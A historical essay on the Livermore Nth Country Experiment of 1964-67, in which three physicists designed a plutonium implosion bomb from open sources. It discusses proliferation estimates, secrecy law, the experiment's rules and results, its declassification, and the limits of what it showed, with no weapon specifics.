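# The Nth Country Experiment and whether design knowledge was ever what held back nuclear weapons

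## What does a country need to build a nuclear weapon?

A fission bomb, the simplest kind of nuclear weapon, gets its energy from a chain reaction that splits the nuclei of uranium or plutonium atoms. The United States exploded the first one in July 1945, at the end of its wartime Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union followed in 1949 and Britain in 1952. American officials spent much of the next two decades trying to work out which countries would be next and how hard it would be for them. As part of that effort, the Nth Country Experiment ran from 1964 to 1967 at the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government. Livermore had three young physicists with no weapons experience design a fission bomb from published literature. It judged their design credible, meaning that weapons experts would expect it to give a militarily significant yield. How worrying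 that result is depends on what else a country needs to build a bomb.

*The Less Apparent Component*, Dennis's 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, lists among the things a country needs to build a nuclear weapon enriched uranium or plutonium, scientists, computers, processing plants, experts in electronics and materials, money, a place to test, and institutions that can manage a very large building project. Dennis calls the list incomplete, and a country also needs the will to have the weapon.

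### The steps of a weapons program

A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, which means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains less than one percent of the isotope (the variant of the element) that a bomb needs. An enrichment plant raises that share, but the work is slow because the isotopes are chemically almost identical and differ only slightly in weight. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a country makes it by leaving uranium in a nuclear reactor and then chemically extracting the plutonium from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. Both routes need heavy industry, either a large enrichment plant or a reactor with a chemical plant that can handle intensely radioactive fuel.

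A weapon design consists of the drawings, specifications and supporting calculations for a device. A gun-type weapon fires one piece of fissile material into another to start the chain reaction, while an implosion-type weapon uses conventional explosives to squeeze the material from all sides. Design requires physicists, computing and some experiments with explosives, but no large industrial plant.

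To build the weapon from its drawings, a country needs specialist workshops and people who can work with explosives, electronics and toxic metals that are hard to work with, though on a far smaller scale than producing the metal requires. It then needs a site and instruments for testing, and finally a means of delivering the weapon to a target. Delivery can be the cheapest item or the most expensive, because an existing bomber or a modified airliner can carry a crude weapon, whereas a missile force needs its own aerospace industry.

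In June 1963 the US intelligence agencies estimated the cost of a minimal program that would produce one or two plutonium weapons a year. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), a National Intelligence Estimate setting out the agencies' agreed judgment for the President and his officials, put it at $140 million to $180 million up to the first detonation and another $20 million to $30 million a year after that. About half of the initial sum would go on basic research facilities, and $40 million to $50 million on materials and plutonium production. Research, development and fabrication of the weapon, of which design was only a part, would take $30 million to $40 million, a little over a fifth of the initial sum.

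This was cheap, if the estimate was right. The National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005), a collection of declassified papers from a research institute in Washington, converts the upper figure to just under $1 billion in 2005 dollars. But the analysts said that a country without a substantial technological base could not build a weapon at any price unless it had considerable foreign help. They also expected costs to rise steeply for more ambitious programs. A program for 15 to 30 weapons a year would cost $600 million to $700 million before its first detonation. The three missile submarines that France was planning would cost $1.5 billion to $2 billion without their warheads, roughly ten times as much as the whole minimal program.

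The price list shows where the money goes, but not which steps delay a program most, because a cheap step can take longer than an expensive one.

### A simple model of the bottleneck

The bottleneck of a program is the step that sets its finishing date, so that shortening it, and only it, brings the result sooner. Work on material and work on design can go on side by side, and nobody can assemble a bomb until both are ready. That gives a rough formula:

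time to a bomb = max(time for material, time for design) + time for assembly

Here "max" means the longer of the two times, and "assembly" covers everything between having both ingredients and having a finished device. Suppose material takes 6 years, design 2.5 and assembly 1. These numbers, like all the others in the table, are invented.

| Case (invented numbers, in years) | Material | Design | Assembly | Total |
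|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from nothing | 6 | 2.5 | 1 | 7 |
| Someone supplies a free design | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Material production takes half as long | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Material already in hand | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Material in hand and a free design | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The free design saves the first country no time, because its physicists would have finished their own design 3.5 years before the plutonium arrived. For the country that already has its material, the free design cuts the wait from 3.5 years to 1. In general, a free design saves time only if the design would take longer than the material, and the time saved is the difference between the two.

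Intelligence analysts predicted dates in much the same way. The CIA's 1963 estimate based the date of China's first bomb on a reactor seen in recent photographs. If the reactor had started in early 1962, the earliest possible date, and chemical separation and metalworking went smoothly, China might test in early 1964. With normal difficulties, the test would come in late 1964 or later. The calculation did not include the time Chinese physicists might need to design a bomb.

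For countries that had not yet decided to build a weapon, the same analysts estimated the time from a decision to a first device. They gave Canada one to two years, Israel and Sweden two to three, India and West Germany four to five, and Italy and Japan five to six. West Germany and Japan had plenty of good physicists, so the differences presumably reflect how far each country had got with reactors and plutonium, though the analysts' table does not break the estimates down by step.

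The formula is crude, and its simplifications do not always favor the same conclusion. It treats material and design as separate, but in practice the material can affect which design will work. Dennis recounts that the Manhattan Project's physicists planned to use a gun-type weapon for plutonium too, but had to switch to implosion once they understood how the plutonium they were getting behaved. A country that already has a design may therefore find that it does not suit the material it obtains.

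The formula also uses fixed times, but real programs don't know in advance how long each step will take. Suppose material will take either 2 years or 10, with equal chances. The average is 6 years, well above the 2.5 years for design, but if material takes only 2 years, the design delays the program by half a year. Having a finished design at the start would therefore save a quarter of a year on average, whereas it would save nothing if material were certain to take 6 years.

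The formula also leaves out two things about knowledge. First, "design" covers only the design of the weapon, but published science also helps people build reactors and reprocessing plants, so it can shorten the material track too. CIA analysts made a similar point when they wrote that the spread of information made expensive mistakes less likely. Second, the formula does not distinguish between a design on paper and one in the heads of people who can carry it out. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can pass on through documents alone. Tacit knowledge is the skill and judgment that people gain by practice or from one another, which documents do not fully convey. People have long disputed how much of the knowledge needed to make a bomb is tacit.

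Finally, a government has to decide to start a program, and the formula does not cover that decision or the government's patience when a test fails. The 1963 analysts thought that differences in political determination would probably affect the spread of nuclear weapons more than differences in wealth and technical skill.

### The "Nth country" problem

When only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had the bomb, officials in Washington called the worry that later led to the experiment the "fourth country" problem. A long intelligence paper by the State Department (1957) fed into the first National Intelligence Estimate on the problem, in June of that year. According to the National Security Archive's 2005 collection, analysts judged in that estimate that up to ten countries had the potential to make nuclear weapons on a limited scale, and thought it nearly certain that more countries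 would possess them within the next decade. The 1958 analysts were more cautious about numbers but more pessimistic about the consequences. They expected that in most cases new nuclear powers would make general war materially more likely, because local conflicts could expand, which the 1957 analysts had not expected.

France tested its first bomb in February 1960 and became the fourth country with nuclear weapons. Since nobody could tell how many would follow, analysts began writing "Nth", after the letter mathematicians use for an unspecified whole number. An Nth country was the next state to get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), introducing newly declassified papers on the experiment, dates the change of phrase to the French test. The change can't have been sudden, because the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, used "The 'Nth Country' Problem"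 in the title of a memorandum dated 15 February 1960, two days after the French explosion.

During the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy predicted that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). At a news conference on 21 March 1963, a reporter asked whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy said he was persisting with one because he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, *The President's News Conference*, 1963). He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world in which as many as 25 nations had the weapons, and he called that the greatest possible danger.

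Three months later, Kennedy's own intelligence agencies were less alarmed. Their 1963 estimate counted eight countries, besides France, that had the money and physical means to acquire a nuclear force within ten years. But the agencies believed that only China had begun a weapons program, expected that Israel would probably try, and did not foresee widespread proliferation over the decade. Their forecast was lower than Kennedy's in large part because they separated the countries that could build a bomb from those that would. It was also more accurate. By 1970 there were six nuclear powers, the existing four plus China and Israel. China tested a weapon in October 1964. Israel acquired one without announcing it, and the historian Avner Cohen, whom the Archive follows on this, dates its first operational weapon to 1967.

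The same estimate nonetheless gave a reason to take design seriously. It counted more than a hundred reactors running or under construction in states without nuclear weapons, most of them small research machines. It described the plutonium route as "a well marked trail" that in its early stages looks much like a civilian energy program. It also forecast that a growing number of countries would pursue nuclear energy right up to the threshold of a weapon, and said Sweden and India were apparently doing so already. A country in that position is near the lower rows of the table above. It has done most of its waiting for material before it decides whether to build a weapon, and the design may well be the main work left.

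### Restricted Data

American law tried to keep design knowledge secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a category of secret information called Restricted Data, which Congress first created in the 1946 Act. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page, the 1954 definition covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of "special nuclear material" (roughly, fissile material); and the use of that material to produce energy, except information that officials have declassified or otherwise removed from the category.

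Restricted Data is commonly called "born classified" because information that fits the definition is secret from the moment anyone creates it, whereas ordinary information becomes secret only when an official decides that it needs protection. Under *42 U.S.C. § 2162*, Restricted Data stays secret until the government finds that publishing it would pose no "undue risk to the common defense and security".

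A bomb design is legally secret even if someone works it out from library books. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) gives the official position that weapon information is Restricted Data no matter who sponsors the work. Dobson and Selden were physicists from the experiment, and James Frank was the Livermore weapons designer who edited the project's reports. Their briefings on the design drew only on unclassified sources, but the contents were still secret by law. Someone remarked that the proper marking would be "Unclassified-Restricted Data".

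Frank recalled that after the Second World War many people seemed to believe the atomic bomb had a secret that would fit on a few sheets of paper. Most technical people disagreed. They thought stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that knowledge and understanding were much harder to pass on and at least as important to the success of a design program. Livermore wanted to find out the least that a country would need, which nobody had studied very thoroughly. Frank took the Nth country to be a small nation that wanted a stockpile of ten to twenty fission weapons, and he thought it would face two large technical problems: producing the nuclear material and designing the weapon.

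Livermore set out to measure only the formula's design time, for a country with no access to secrets. It left aside the material, the politics, the engineering and the fabrication. It asked whether two or three capable physicists, with only the open literature and some laboratory support, could produce a design that weapons experts would expect to work, and how long that would take.

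## What happened in the Nth Country Experiment?

Livermore wrote four reports on the experiment and classified all of them. The first, finished in December 1966, is the physicists' full account of their design. Frank's *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967) is a shorter version with the laboratory's comments. The third collects the written questions and answers exchanged by the physicists and the laboratory. The fourth, the 1969 report by Dobson and colleagues, is mostly the transcript of a briefing. The government has released only the second and the fourth, with most of the technical passages blacked out. Participants wrote both at the time or soon afterwards. Many of the livelier details in later articles come from interviews that two of the physicists gave in 2003, some 36 years after the experiment.

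### The physicists

In the spring of 1964 David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, came to Livermore on one-year postdoctoral appointments. Dobson had studied chemistry and then experimental atomic physics at Berkeley. Pipkorn had trained as an electrical engineer at Princeton before taking a doctorate in solid-state physics at Illinois. They agreed to spend half their time on the bomb and the rest on ordinary research. Livermore expected the project to last a year but reappointed both men for a second. In March 1965 it added Robert Selden, who had written his thesis on liquid helium at Wisconsin. Selden was an Army officer fulfilling a service obligation from college, and the Army let him work on the bomb full time.

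In his job interview, Selden tried hard to recall what nuclear physics he knew, but the man from Livermore didn't seem to mind that it was very little. Selden found the interview very strange and understood it only afterwards.

Before the experiment ended, Dobson and Selden recorded what they had known at the start. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics. He had a general idea of how a bomb works, knew of both the gun and implosion methods, and had seen an exhibit that imitated a chain reaction with mousetraps and ping-pong balls. Selden had taken a one-semester course from a professor who had worked at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, and who spent part of one lecture reminiscing about it. Selden had heard of the gun method in that course. As far as he could remember, he had never heard of implosion, and all he knew about explosives was that TNT was the name of one. Pipkorn's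 starting knowledge is recorded only secondhand, in Selden's account that Pipkorn told him he had no relevant experience either.

They knew little about weapons, but they were above-average physicists. According to the National Security Archive, someone at one of the later briefings asked Frank whether any three physicists could have done the same. He effectively said no, because Livermore chose its staff strictly and its postdoctoral researchers more strictly still. He put all three in the top quartile of American physicists with doctorates.

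### The rules

Livermore drew up the ground rules in April 1964, and A. J. Hudgins, later the physicists' main contact there, set them out in a memorandum. The physicists were to design, with a modest effort, an explosive with a "militarily significant yield", but nobody put a number on the yield. Hudgins suggested that they imagine a small nation for which a few such weapons would make a significant difference in foreign relations. When later asked whether they had received a definition, the physicists quoted that passage and said it was all they had been told.

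The participants could use any unclassified information as long as they recorded its source. They also had to keep written notes of their progress and avoid anything classified. That last rule was awkward because their own design would be Restricted Data, so they needed security clearances and had to work inside a weapons laboratory, among people who already knew the answers. An informal committee of those people oversaw the experiment and allowed communication only in writing. Frank explained in 1969 that the committee wanted to avoid leaks such as a raised eyebrow or a look of surprise.

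The committee also stood in for the technical staff that a real country would have. When the physicists wanted a calculation or an experiment, they wrote down the problem and the result they wanted, and laboratory staff did the work using only information from the open literature. The staff sent back the results of computer calculations but not the programs, and answered only what was asked. Frank compared them to a New Englander who confirms that a road goes to Boston but doesn't tell the tourist he is driving the wrong way.

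Dobson and Selden kept track of everything that might have given them a hint, including the buildings they had entered and the open days they had attended. When a colleague began telling Dobson about the most surprising thing he had learned about thermonuclear weapons, Dobson cut him off and left. In December 1965 all three went to a talk for staff families on the laboratory's weapons, where the speaker announced that he would try not to say anything useful to an Nth country that might be listening. They also wondered about an odd paperweight on a desk down the hall, but they did not want to ask what it was and never found out. Selden admitted that they had probably started speculating about it only because it was at Livermore.

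Both men thought these episodes had given them little or nothing. Outsiders can't check this judgment because the censors removed some of the entries. Selden reasonably pointed out that a real Nth country would probably be much better than they were at finding out what went on at Livermore.

Frank thought the isolation also deprived the physicists of a vital chance to explain and defend their ideas to equally able colleagues with different backgrounds. The physicists complained that they spent a great deal of time wording their requests and working out what the answers meant. Another rule made the job easier by having them assume that any material could be made into any shape, so the experiment did not test manufacture.

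### Why they chose the harder bomb

The physicists decided early on that they had time to develop only one type of weapon. By December 1964 they had chosen plutonium implosion, although the gun method looked easier to them because it relied on familiar technology.

Some of their reasons for choosing implosion concerned the imaginary country. Its "Treasury Department" had told them it could pay to produce enriched uranium or plutonium, but not both. They thought the two cost about the same, and preferred plutonium because making it would force the country to develop reactors, which they saw as a long-term advantage. Choosing plutonium ruled out a gun design, as it had in the Manhattan Project. They also thought implosion had more room for later improvement, and noted that the implosion bombs of 1945 had greater yields than the gun bomb.

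The physicists wrote that they also chose implosion because it seemed a more sophisticated and challenging problem, "and hence appealing". Livermore's reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, remarked that a government might care more about quick results than about an appealing problem.

The physicists wrote that they could have designed and submitted a uranium gun weapon much sooner, for two main reasons, both of which the censors have removed. The time they took is therefore an estimate for the slower of the two bomb types, not the least time in which their method could have produced some kind of bomb design. A real country's fissile material may determine which type it can build. A country with enriched uranium can use the gun and has the shorter design job, while a country with plutonium faces roughly the problem that Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden set themselves.

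### The first design and the year after it

For the first year and a half, the work progressed unevenly. Dobson and Pipkorn were part-time, and the three tended to work separately and sometimes duplicated each other's efforts. They worked hardest when the committee was about to look at their notebooks. They knew that senior weapons scientists were answering their requests, and they put off some questions and never asked others because they were embarrassed.

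Even so, by December 1965 they had a complete implosion design, which they called the Early Design. They later divided their progress to that point into two phases. In the first, they came to understand the basic ideas of a bomb, a level of understanding they thought a published policy study already showed. In the second, they turned those ideas into a specific device, supported by rough calculations.

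The third phase was unplanned. Around the end of 1965, the physicists felt that they had to complete certain calculations before they could submit anything. They expected this to take a month or two, but it took most of the following year. The calculations unexpectedly gave them a much better understanding of how their device would behave and led to a revised design. They recognized the three phases only later, when they were writing their report.

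The participants wrote that if they had known how long it would take to reach their final understanding, they would have submitted a design from the second phase. Nobody proposed this at the time. They thought a design had to work to be credible, and they assumed the test would end the experiment. A real country could explode an early device, see what went wrong and try again, if it had material to spare and did not mind other countries noticing.

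How much shorter the experiment could have been depends on whether the Early Design would have worked. The physicists assessed it in 1966, using what they had learned since, but their conclusions are redacted. If it would have given a militarily significant yield, they spent much of the last year making sure their design would work. Otherwise, they needed the extra year to produce a credible design, and a country that stopped in December 1965 would have had a design that didn't work.

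The physicists produced two versions of their final design in April 1966 and submitted the second as final in September. They kept underestimating how long they would take to finish. At one point they skipped a request to the laboratory to save time, then spent considerably more time satisfying themselves that their own estimates were good enough. The full report went to the committee in December. In February 1967 they changed their prediction of the yield, and Frank joked that such last-minute changes were traditional.

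The device's April 1967 test was hypothetical. The physicists listed the measurements they would want from an explosion, and Livermore's test group then told them to assume it had happened and gave them results. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes*, an article on the 2025 release, describes the project as an attempt to see whether the physicists could design and test a weapon, but nobody built the one they designed.

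On 10 April the committee gave a small party to mark N reaching six, because five countries had already tested a bomb. The cake had "Welcome to the Club" written on it.

### Three person-years

The effort is usually summarized as three person-years, a figure the physicists based on the share of his time each man worked in the first year and a half and in 1966. The table below shows those shares multiplied by the length of each period.

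| Person-years | May 1964 to December 1965 | 1966 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dobson (quarter time, then half time) | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Pipkorn (half time, then none) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Selden (full time for the last half-year, then all year) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Together | 1.63 | 1.50 | 3.13 |

The figures are rough. According to Selden's biographical note in the same report, he worked full time from March 1965, which would add about a third of a person-year. Either way, he did close to half the work despite joining last. The first complete design took somewhat more than half of the total effort, and an unplanned further year took the rest.

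It is harder to tell how much of the three person-years went into design. The physicists wrote in December 1966 that preparing their final report had taken about four months, or half a person-year, but that they couldn't subtract all of that time because writing had clarified their ideas. Frank said in 1969 that almost half of the total had gone into the final report "and other documentation", a wider category that may include the notebooks and written requests. By these accounts, the design itself took between one and a half and a little over two and a half person-years.

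The experiment took about two years and seven months, from May 1964 to the complete report in December 1966. A determined government would need less time, since for most of that period the team amounted to one or one and a half full-time people. Three physicists working full time might have finished in somewhat over a year if they could have divided the work perfectly, which is impossible in practice. The experiment therefore suggests that designing an implosion weapon would take very good physicists between one and three years, with a first-class laboratory answering their letters.

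### The verdict

In December 1966, the physicists said they believed their final design was credible without a test. They saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon, the far more powerful kind that uses fusion, without testing, but added that they had once felt much the same about fission and might change their minds with more study. They also compared themselves with wartime Los Alamos, which had more people, more experience, some of the world's best physicists and a far stronger reason to hurry. Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden, however, knew from the beginning that a bomb could be built, and they had twenty years of published science to draw on.

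The laboratory's opinion is harder to find because the censors removed the two statements in which Frank summed up the experiment's conclusions. The critique by Eby and Germain, which disputed how sure the physicists could be of their predicted yield, survives only in fragments. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, argued from what remains that the summary report contained no sign that anyone but the physicists thought the design would work. He thought it unwarranted to cite the experiment as proof that designing a bomb had become easy.

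He was writing before the 1969 report came out. In that report Frank tells his audience that two facts about the experiment are unclassified: the physicists used only unclassified sources, and the experiment succeeded. One surviving question from the briefings was whether Livermore was surprised by the success. According to the National Security Archive, the State Department official who announced a December 1967 briefing at the department wrote that the three physicists had achieved a "workable" design.

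Livermore did call the experiment a success at the time, which weakens Wellerstein's doubts but does not eliminate them. None of the three statements gives the yield that the laboratory calculated or the yield that would have counted as militarily significant. The State Department official was presumably repeating what he had heard at a briefing. All three statements may well go back to a single judgment by Frank's committee, whose reasoning is still secret.

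The best-known account of the verdict is Dobson's recollection, 35 years later, of a remark by Frank. In 2003 Dobson told Oliver Burkeman of the *Guardian* that Frank had taken him and Selden aside after their last presentation at Livermore and said that the bomb, if built, would have made "a pretty impressive bang". When they asked how impressive, Frank said it was on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein, who quotes the exchange, calls the phrase fairly empty because it could cover a wide range of yields.

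The documents don't support the account in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), in which the physicists hand in their design, hear nothing, and go on tour without knowing whether it works. Frank wrote in the 1967 report that the physicists received the test results, and Selden began the 1968 version of the briefing by telling the audience that the physicists had designed a credible explosive with a militarily significant yield. The test results may have been only the measurements the physicists had asked for, without the laboratory's own opinion of the bomb. That would partly reconcile the two accounts, since Frank's remark could still have been news to them. The released text isn't full enough to settle the question.

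### The briefings

Livermore then sent Dobson and Selden to give briefings on their bomb. After trying out the briefing at Livermore and the RAND Corporation, they gave it to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the weapons laboratories, and to the CIA, the State Department, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the US Intelligence Board and the congressional committee on atomic energy. In the summer of 1968 they presented the final version at Los Alamos, at Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, and at Livermore. Pipkorn, who had left the project at the end of 1965 and joined the regular staff, did not take part.

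They took turns delivering the briefing, as a parody of the *Huntley-Brinkley Report*, a television news program with two anchormen. Selden showed a cartoon of himself working in the Nth country's laboratory with a do-it-yourself kit and a black cat. A psychologist friend had drawn it when she heard he was going to Livermore, without knowing how well it fitted. Over the months, they cut most of the physics and talked more about why they had made their decisions and what the experiment had been like.

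Livermore wanted to keep Dobson and Selden in what Frank called their "unclassified" state during the briefings, so Frank asked listeners not to give anything away in their questions. The 1969 report lists more than ninety of those questions, but censors have blacked out most of them, along with the answers. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), which draws on the interviews of 2003, Dobson and Selden remembered that the civilian officials were stunned and the scientists were not surprised. The two men took this as a sign that they had succeeded.

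Dobson and Selden's isolation ended in September 1968. Livermore's directors and the committee held two open discussions with them, told them how American weapons had developed, and took them to the Nevada Test Site. Dobson left to teach physics. Selden joined Livermore's fission weapon design group and later became chief scientist of the Air Force.

After almost half a year in the design group, Selden wrote an epilogue to the 1969 report that looked back at the experiment. Only the epilogue's opening paragraph is public. His comparison of the experiment with professional design work would be worth more than most of what outsiders have written since, because he was the one person who had tried to design a bomb from the open literature and then seen how professionals did it.

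### How the story came out

Livermore numbered 109 copies of the 1969 report in its main series. It kept 77 and sent the others to officials, the congressional committee and the other laboratories. Few people outside these groups heard of the experiment for a quarter of a century.

In 1995 the Department of Energy released parts of the 1967 summary after a Freedom of Information Act request from the National Security Archive. Wellerstein and some others date the declassification to 2003, probably because the document became widely known then. Dan Stober wrote about the experiment that spring in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Burkeman followed in the *Guardian* in June, and the Archive posted the summary on 1 July. Stober and Burkeman both interviewed Dobson and Selden. Those interviews are the source of the often repeated claims that a machine shop could have made the device from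 the drawings, and that it was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an airplane or a truck. The released parts of the reports don't confirm either claim.

Later accounts also introduced mistakes. Burr's (2003) introduction to the Archive's posting, *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, corrected the *Guardian*'s description of the experiment as a US Army project. The Army contributed Selden, but the laboratory belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission and civilian scientists ran it. Nautilus names the Pentagon as the sponsor. According to the museum's account, Pipkorn quit after a few months and Selden replaced him. By the physicists' own reckoning, Pipkorn worked half-time for a year and a half, the last ten months or so alongside Selden, and his name is on the December 1966 report. Headlines in the *Guardian* and Nautilus call the men students, though all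 three had doctorates. Some accounts name a particular type of implosion design, but it does not appear in the released text of either report.

In January 2025 the National Security Archive published the 1969 report, the State Department's notice and a new copy of the summary. The new material contains more about the briefings and the rules than about the bomb. The censors cut so much that the released text of the 1969 report does not even mention the choice of implosion, which the government had disclosed thirty years earlier. The Archive has appealed, arguing that the Department of Energy may be withholding information it has already released.

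As far as the public record shows, nobody outside the government has seen the physicists' full report of December 1966. Durso (2019), a private requester, asked for it under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency replied that it had found the document but that the declassification review would take a long time, and offered him the summary, which was already public, instead. He asked it to go ahead with the review. In the last message of the exchange, he asked whether his request was still being processed.

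## What did the experiment leave out, and how strong is its result?

The sixth and last rule in Hudgins's memorandum let the physicists assume any material in any shape, with the stated purpose of keeping fabrication and procurement out of the experiment. Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden could therefore draw a plutonium part without asking where the plutonium would come from, who would shape it or how many pieces a workshop would spoil while it learned. They set tolerances for some parts, but no workshop had to meet them.

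Because the experiment studied only design, its result isn't evidence that a country would find it easy to buy or make anything. Designers in a real program have to draw something their own workshops can produce, and they may have to redraw it when the first parts come back wrong. In the 1966 text that Frank reprinted, the physicists hoped the experiment would help people judge how hard it would be for a country to develop nuclear explosives, but they wrote that the judgment itself was clearly outside the scope of their work.

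### What helped the physicists

Any country that tried would share some of the team's advantages, above all the knowledge that a bomb could work, so that knowledge doesn't make the experiment a worse model of an Nth country. Burr quotes General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, testifying in 1945 that the big secret was "that the thing went off", and that nothing else could have told the world's scientists more. In an interview that Nautilus quotes, Dobson later called this knowledge his team's big advantage over the wartime physicists Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller.

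The help from Livermore's staff is harder to discount. The senior scientists who answered the physicists' requests had to keep to the open literature, but an experienced person setting up a calculation by published methods still knows which approximations are safe and what a wrong answer looks like. Hudgins also promised that the committee would get the physicists the best possible response in good time, and few governments could promise their bomb designers that. But the physicists wrote in the report by Dobson and colleagues that coming up with the right questions was a major part of the problem, and nobody at Livermore did that for them.

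The three person-years cover only the three physicists' time and leave out the hours of everyone who ran calculations and experiments for them. No released document gives a figure for those hours.

Some of the experiments were also easier than they would have been in real life. The chronology in Frank's report shows that in late 1965 the physicists adopted one component of their design after a hypothetical test, much like the hypothetical explosion of April 1967. Somebody at Livermore presumably worked out the result for them, whereas a country would have to build the equipment, repeat the test when something broke, and interpret the measurements. It is unclear how many of the other experiments the laboratory carried out.

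The physicists could also use Livermore's computers, though not its weapons programs. In September 1964, four months after the experiment began, the laboratory received the first CDC 6600, the fastest computer of its time according to the Computer History Museum. It is unknown whether the physicists used it. By the summer of 1966 Selden had so many printouts around his desk that a passing colleague asked if he was writing a new code. Few small countries could have matched Livermore's computing in the 1960s, but that advantage has since disappeared. Wellerstein told Gizmodo that any modern desktop would far outperform those machines.

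Frank ranked the three physicists in the top quartile, but he also told his audiences that they were typical of the people Livermore hired. A small country may well have three physicists that good, though it would probably also want them to work on its reactor. In 2012 Wellerstein said he had a hunch that three postdoctoral physicists would not have enough of the right skills and experience to design an implosion bomb they could trust, and that more advanced people with some engineering and chemistry might do better.

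### The log of possible hints

Dobson and Selden's record of possible hints has 28 numbered entries, which Frank printed as an appendix. They explained that they had noted such small things because the people who made the remarks knew the answers. None of the remarks would have counted as a leak if it had come from an outsider who knew nothing about weapons.

In the fall of 1965, for instance, a secretary rushed to collect seminar notices that had apparently gone out before they were declassified, and the physicists concluded that the seminar's subject must be important to the laboratory. In July 1966 Selden heard a colleague drawing on a blackboard next door, caught the word "detonation" and left. When he explained the project to the colleague later that day, the colleague agreed to warn him in future and said that staying to listen would probably have disqualified Selden.

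The log also covers two episodes outside Livermore. At a summer science program in California, Selden met Richard Feynman, who had worked at Los Alamos during the war. They discussed liquid helium, and Feynman reminisced about cracking safes and about Los Alamos's early "computer", which was a group of young women with desk calculators. Censors have blacked out most of the other episode. Selden wrote that it taught him nothing new but perhaps gave him confidence that he too could be a "successful impostor as a bomb designer". Dobson was much encouraged when Selden told him about it.

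The entries that survive look too trivial to have saved the physicists much work. But they are the physicists' own account, so they leave out any hints the men didn't notice, and they include Pipkorn's experiences only as he told them to Selden. The last entry, under a heading about a possible security leak in the literature, is entirely blacked out. The laboratory may have influenced the physicists more by giving them confidence than by giving them facts. Selden thought that perhaps the most important thing he had brought to the experiment was a belief, since censored, about designing nuclear explosives, and Dobson said the same applied to him.

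### What held them back

The physicists progressed more slowly because they worked part-time, were isolated from colleagues, and received written answers limited to what they had asked. In a normal laboratory, a colleague would have caught a mistake quickly, but their mistakes could last until one of the three found them.

They also had no chance to learn from building the device. They wrote that this made submitting a final design in one sense harder than preparing one for a real test in which they took part, where they would have received feedback during construction and could have made changes. A government's designers would normally have that chance, provided the government could obtain the material and make the parts.

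It is hard to judge how much these handicaps added to the total labor, because better communication would have saved hours, but the total also leaves out the hours worked by Livermore's staff. Three person-years could be too high or too low an estimate for a real country, and there was no second team to compare with.

### The reviewers' doubts

The critique by Eby and Germain in Frank's report is the only detailed outside assessment of the design that is even partly public. The reviewers wrote that Livermore's calculations, which used computer programs the physicists didn't have, disagreed with two of the physicists' numbers, both of which are censored. They also could not trace in detail how the physicists got their predictions from the data in the report. They agreed with the physicists that the team had very little firm information about one important property of the device, and they thought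 the result was so sensitive that confidence in the expected yield was "unwarranted". They also called for conservatism in predicting the yield, which suggests that they feared a smaller explosion than the physicists expected.

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History concludes from these remarks that Eby and Germain had little confidence in the experiment's success, which is more than the released sentences show. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a yield of 1 would have been militarily significant, that the physicists predicted 6, and that Livermore calculated 3. The reviewers would have been right to call the prediction unreliable, but the design would still have passed easily. If Livermore had calculated 0.5, the same criticism would have applied and the design would have failed. The public text doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

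The physicists may also have later fixed some of what the reviewers criticized. Part of the critique deals with an early version of the final design, and the physicists made their last corrections in March 1967, just before the hypothetical test.

Wellerstein finds the doubts unsurprising. American and Soviet confidence in nuclear weapons came from thousands of test explosions, which designers used to calibrate their equations. He thinks nobody could simulate a particular design from first principles in 1964, or can today. He adds that people made the same criticism of designs by two American students, John Aristotle Phillips and Dimitri Rotow, in the 1970s. His argument gives less reason to trust the physicists' confidence in their own design, but more reason to trust Livermore's opinion of it, since Livermore could use real test results in its calculations.

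### One team and no fixed pass mark

Livermore ran the experiment once. If only one in twenty such teams could succeed, a single trial would still have a 5 percent chance of success. By the usual statistical standard, one success therefore rules out only success rates below about 5 percent. The experiment shows that such a team can succeed but leaves open whether most would.

The experiment didn't include a second team at a university, with ordinary computers and no weapons designers answering its letters, so it didn't show how much Livermore's help mattered. It also didn't include a team of average physicists, which would have shown how much the result depended on talent.

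The experiment also had no fixed end, because Livermore let the physicists decide when their design was ready. In May 1965 they were still proposing an early test of one component, so if Livermore had held them to the original year, it would have had to report that three capable physicists had not yet designed a bomb. Because Livermore extended the time and set no minimum yield, the experiment could hardly have failed unless the physicists gave up or the laboratory found their finished design plainly useless. Someone at the briefings asked what Livermore would have done if the experiment had not succeeded, but the answer is not public.

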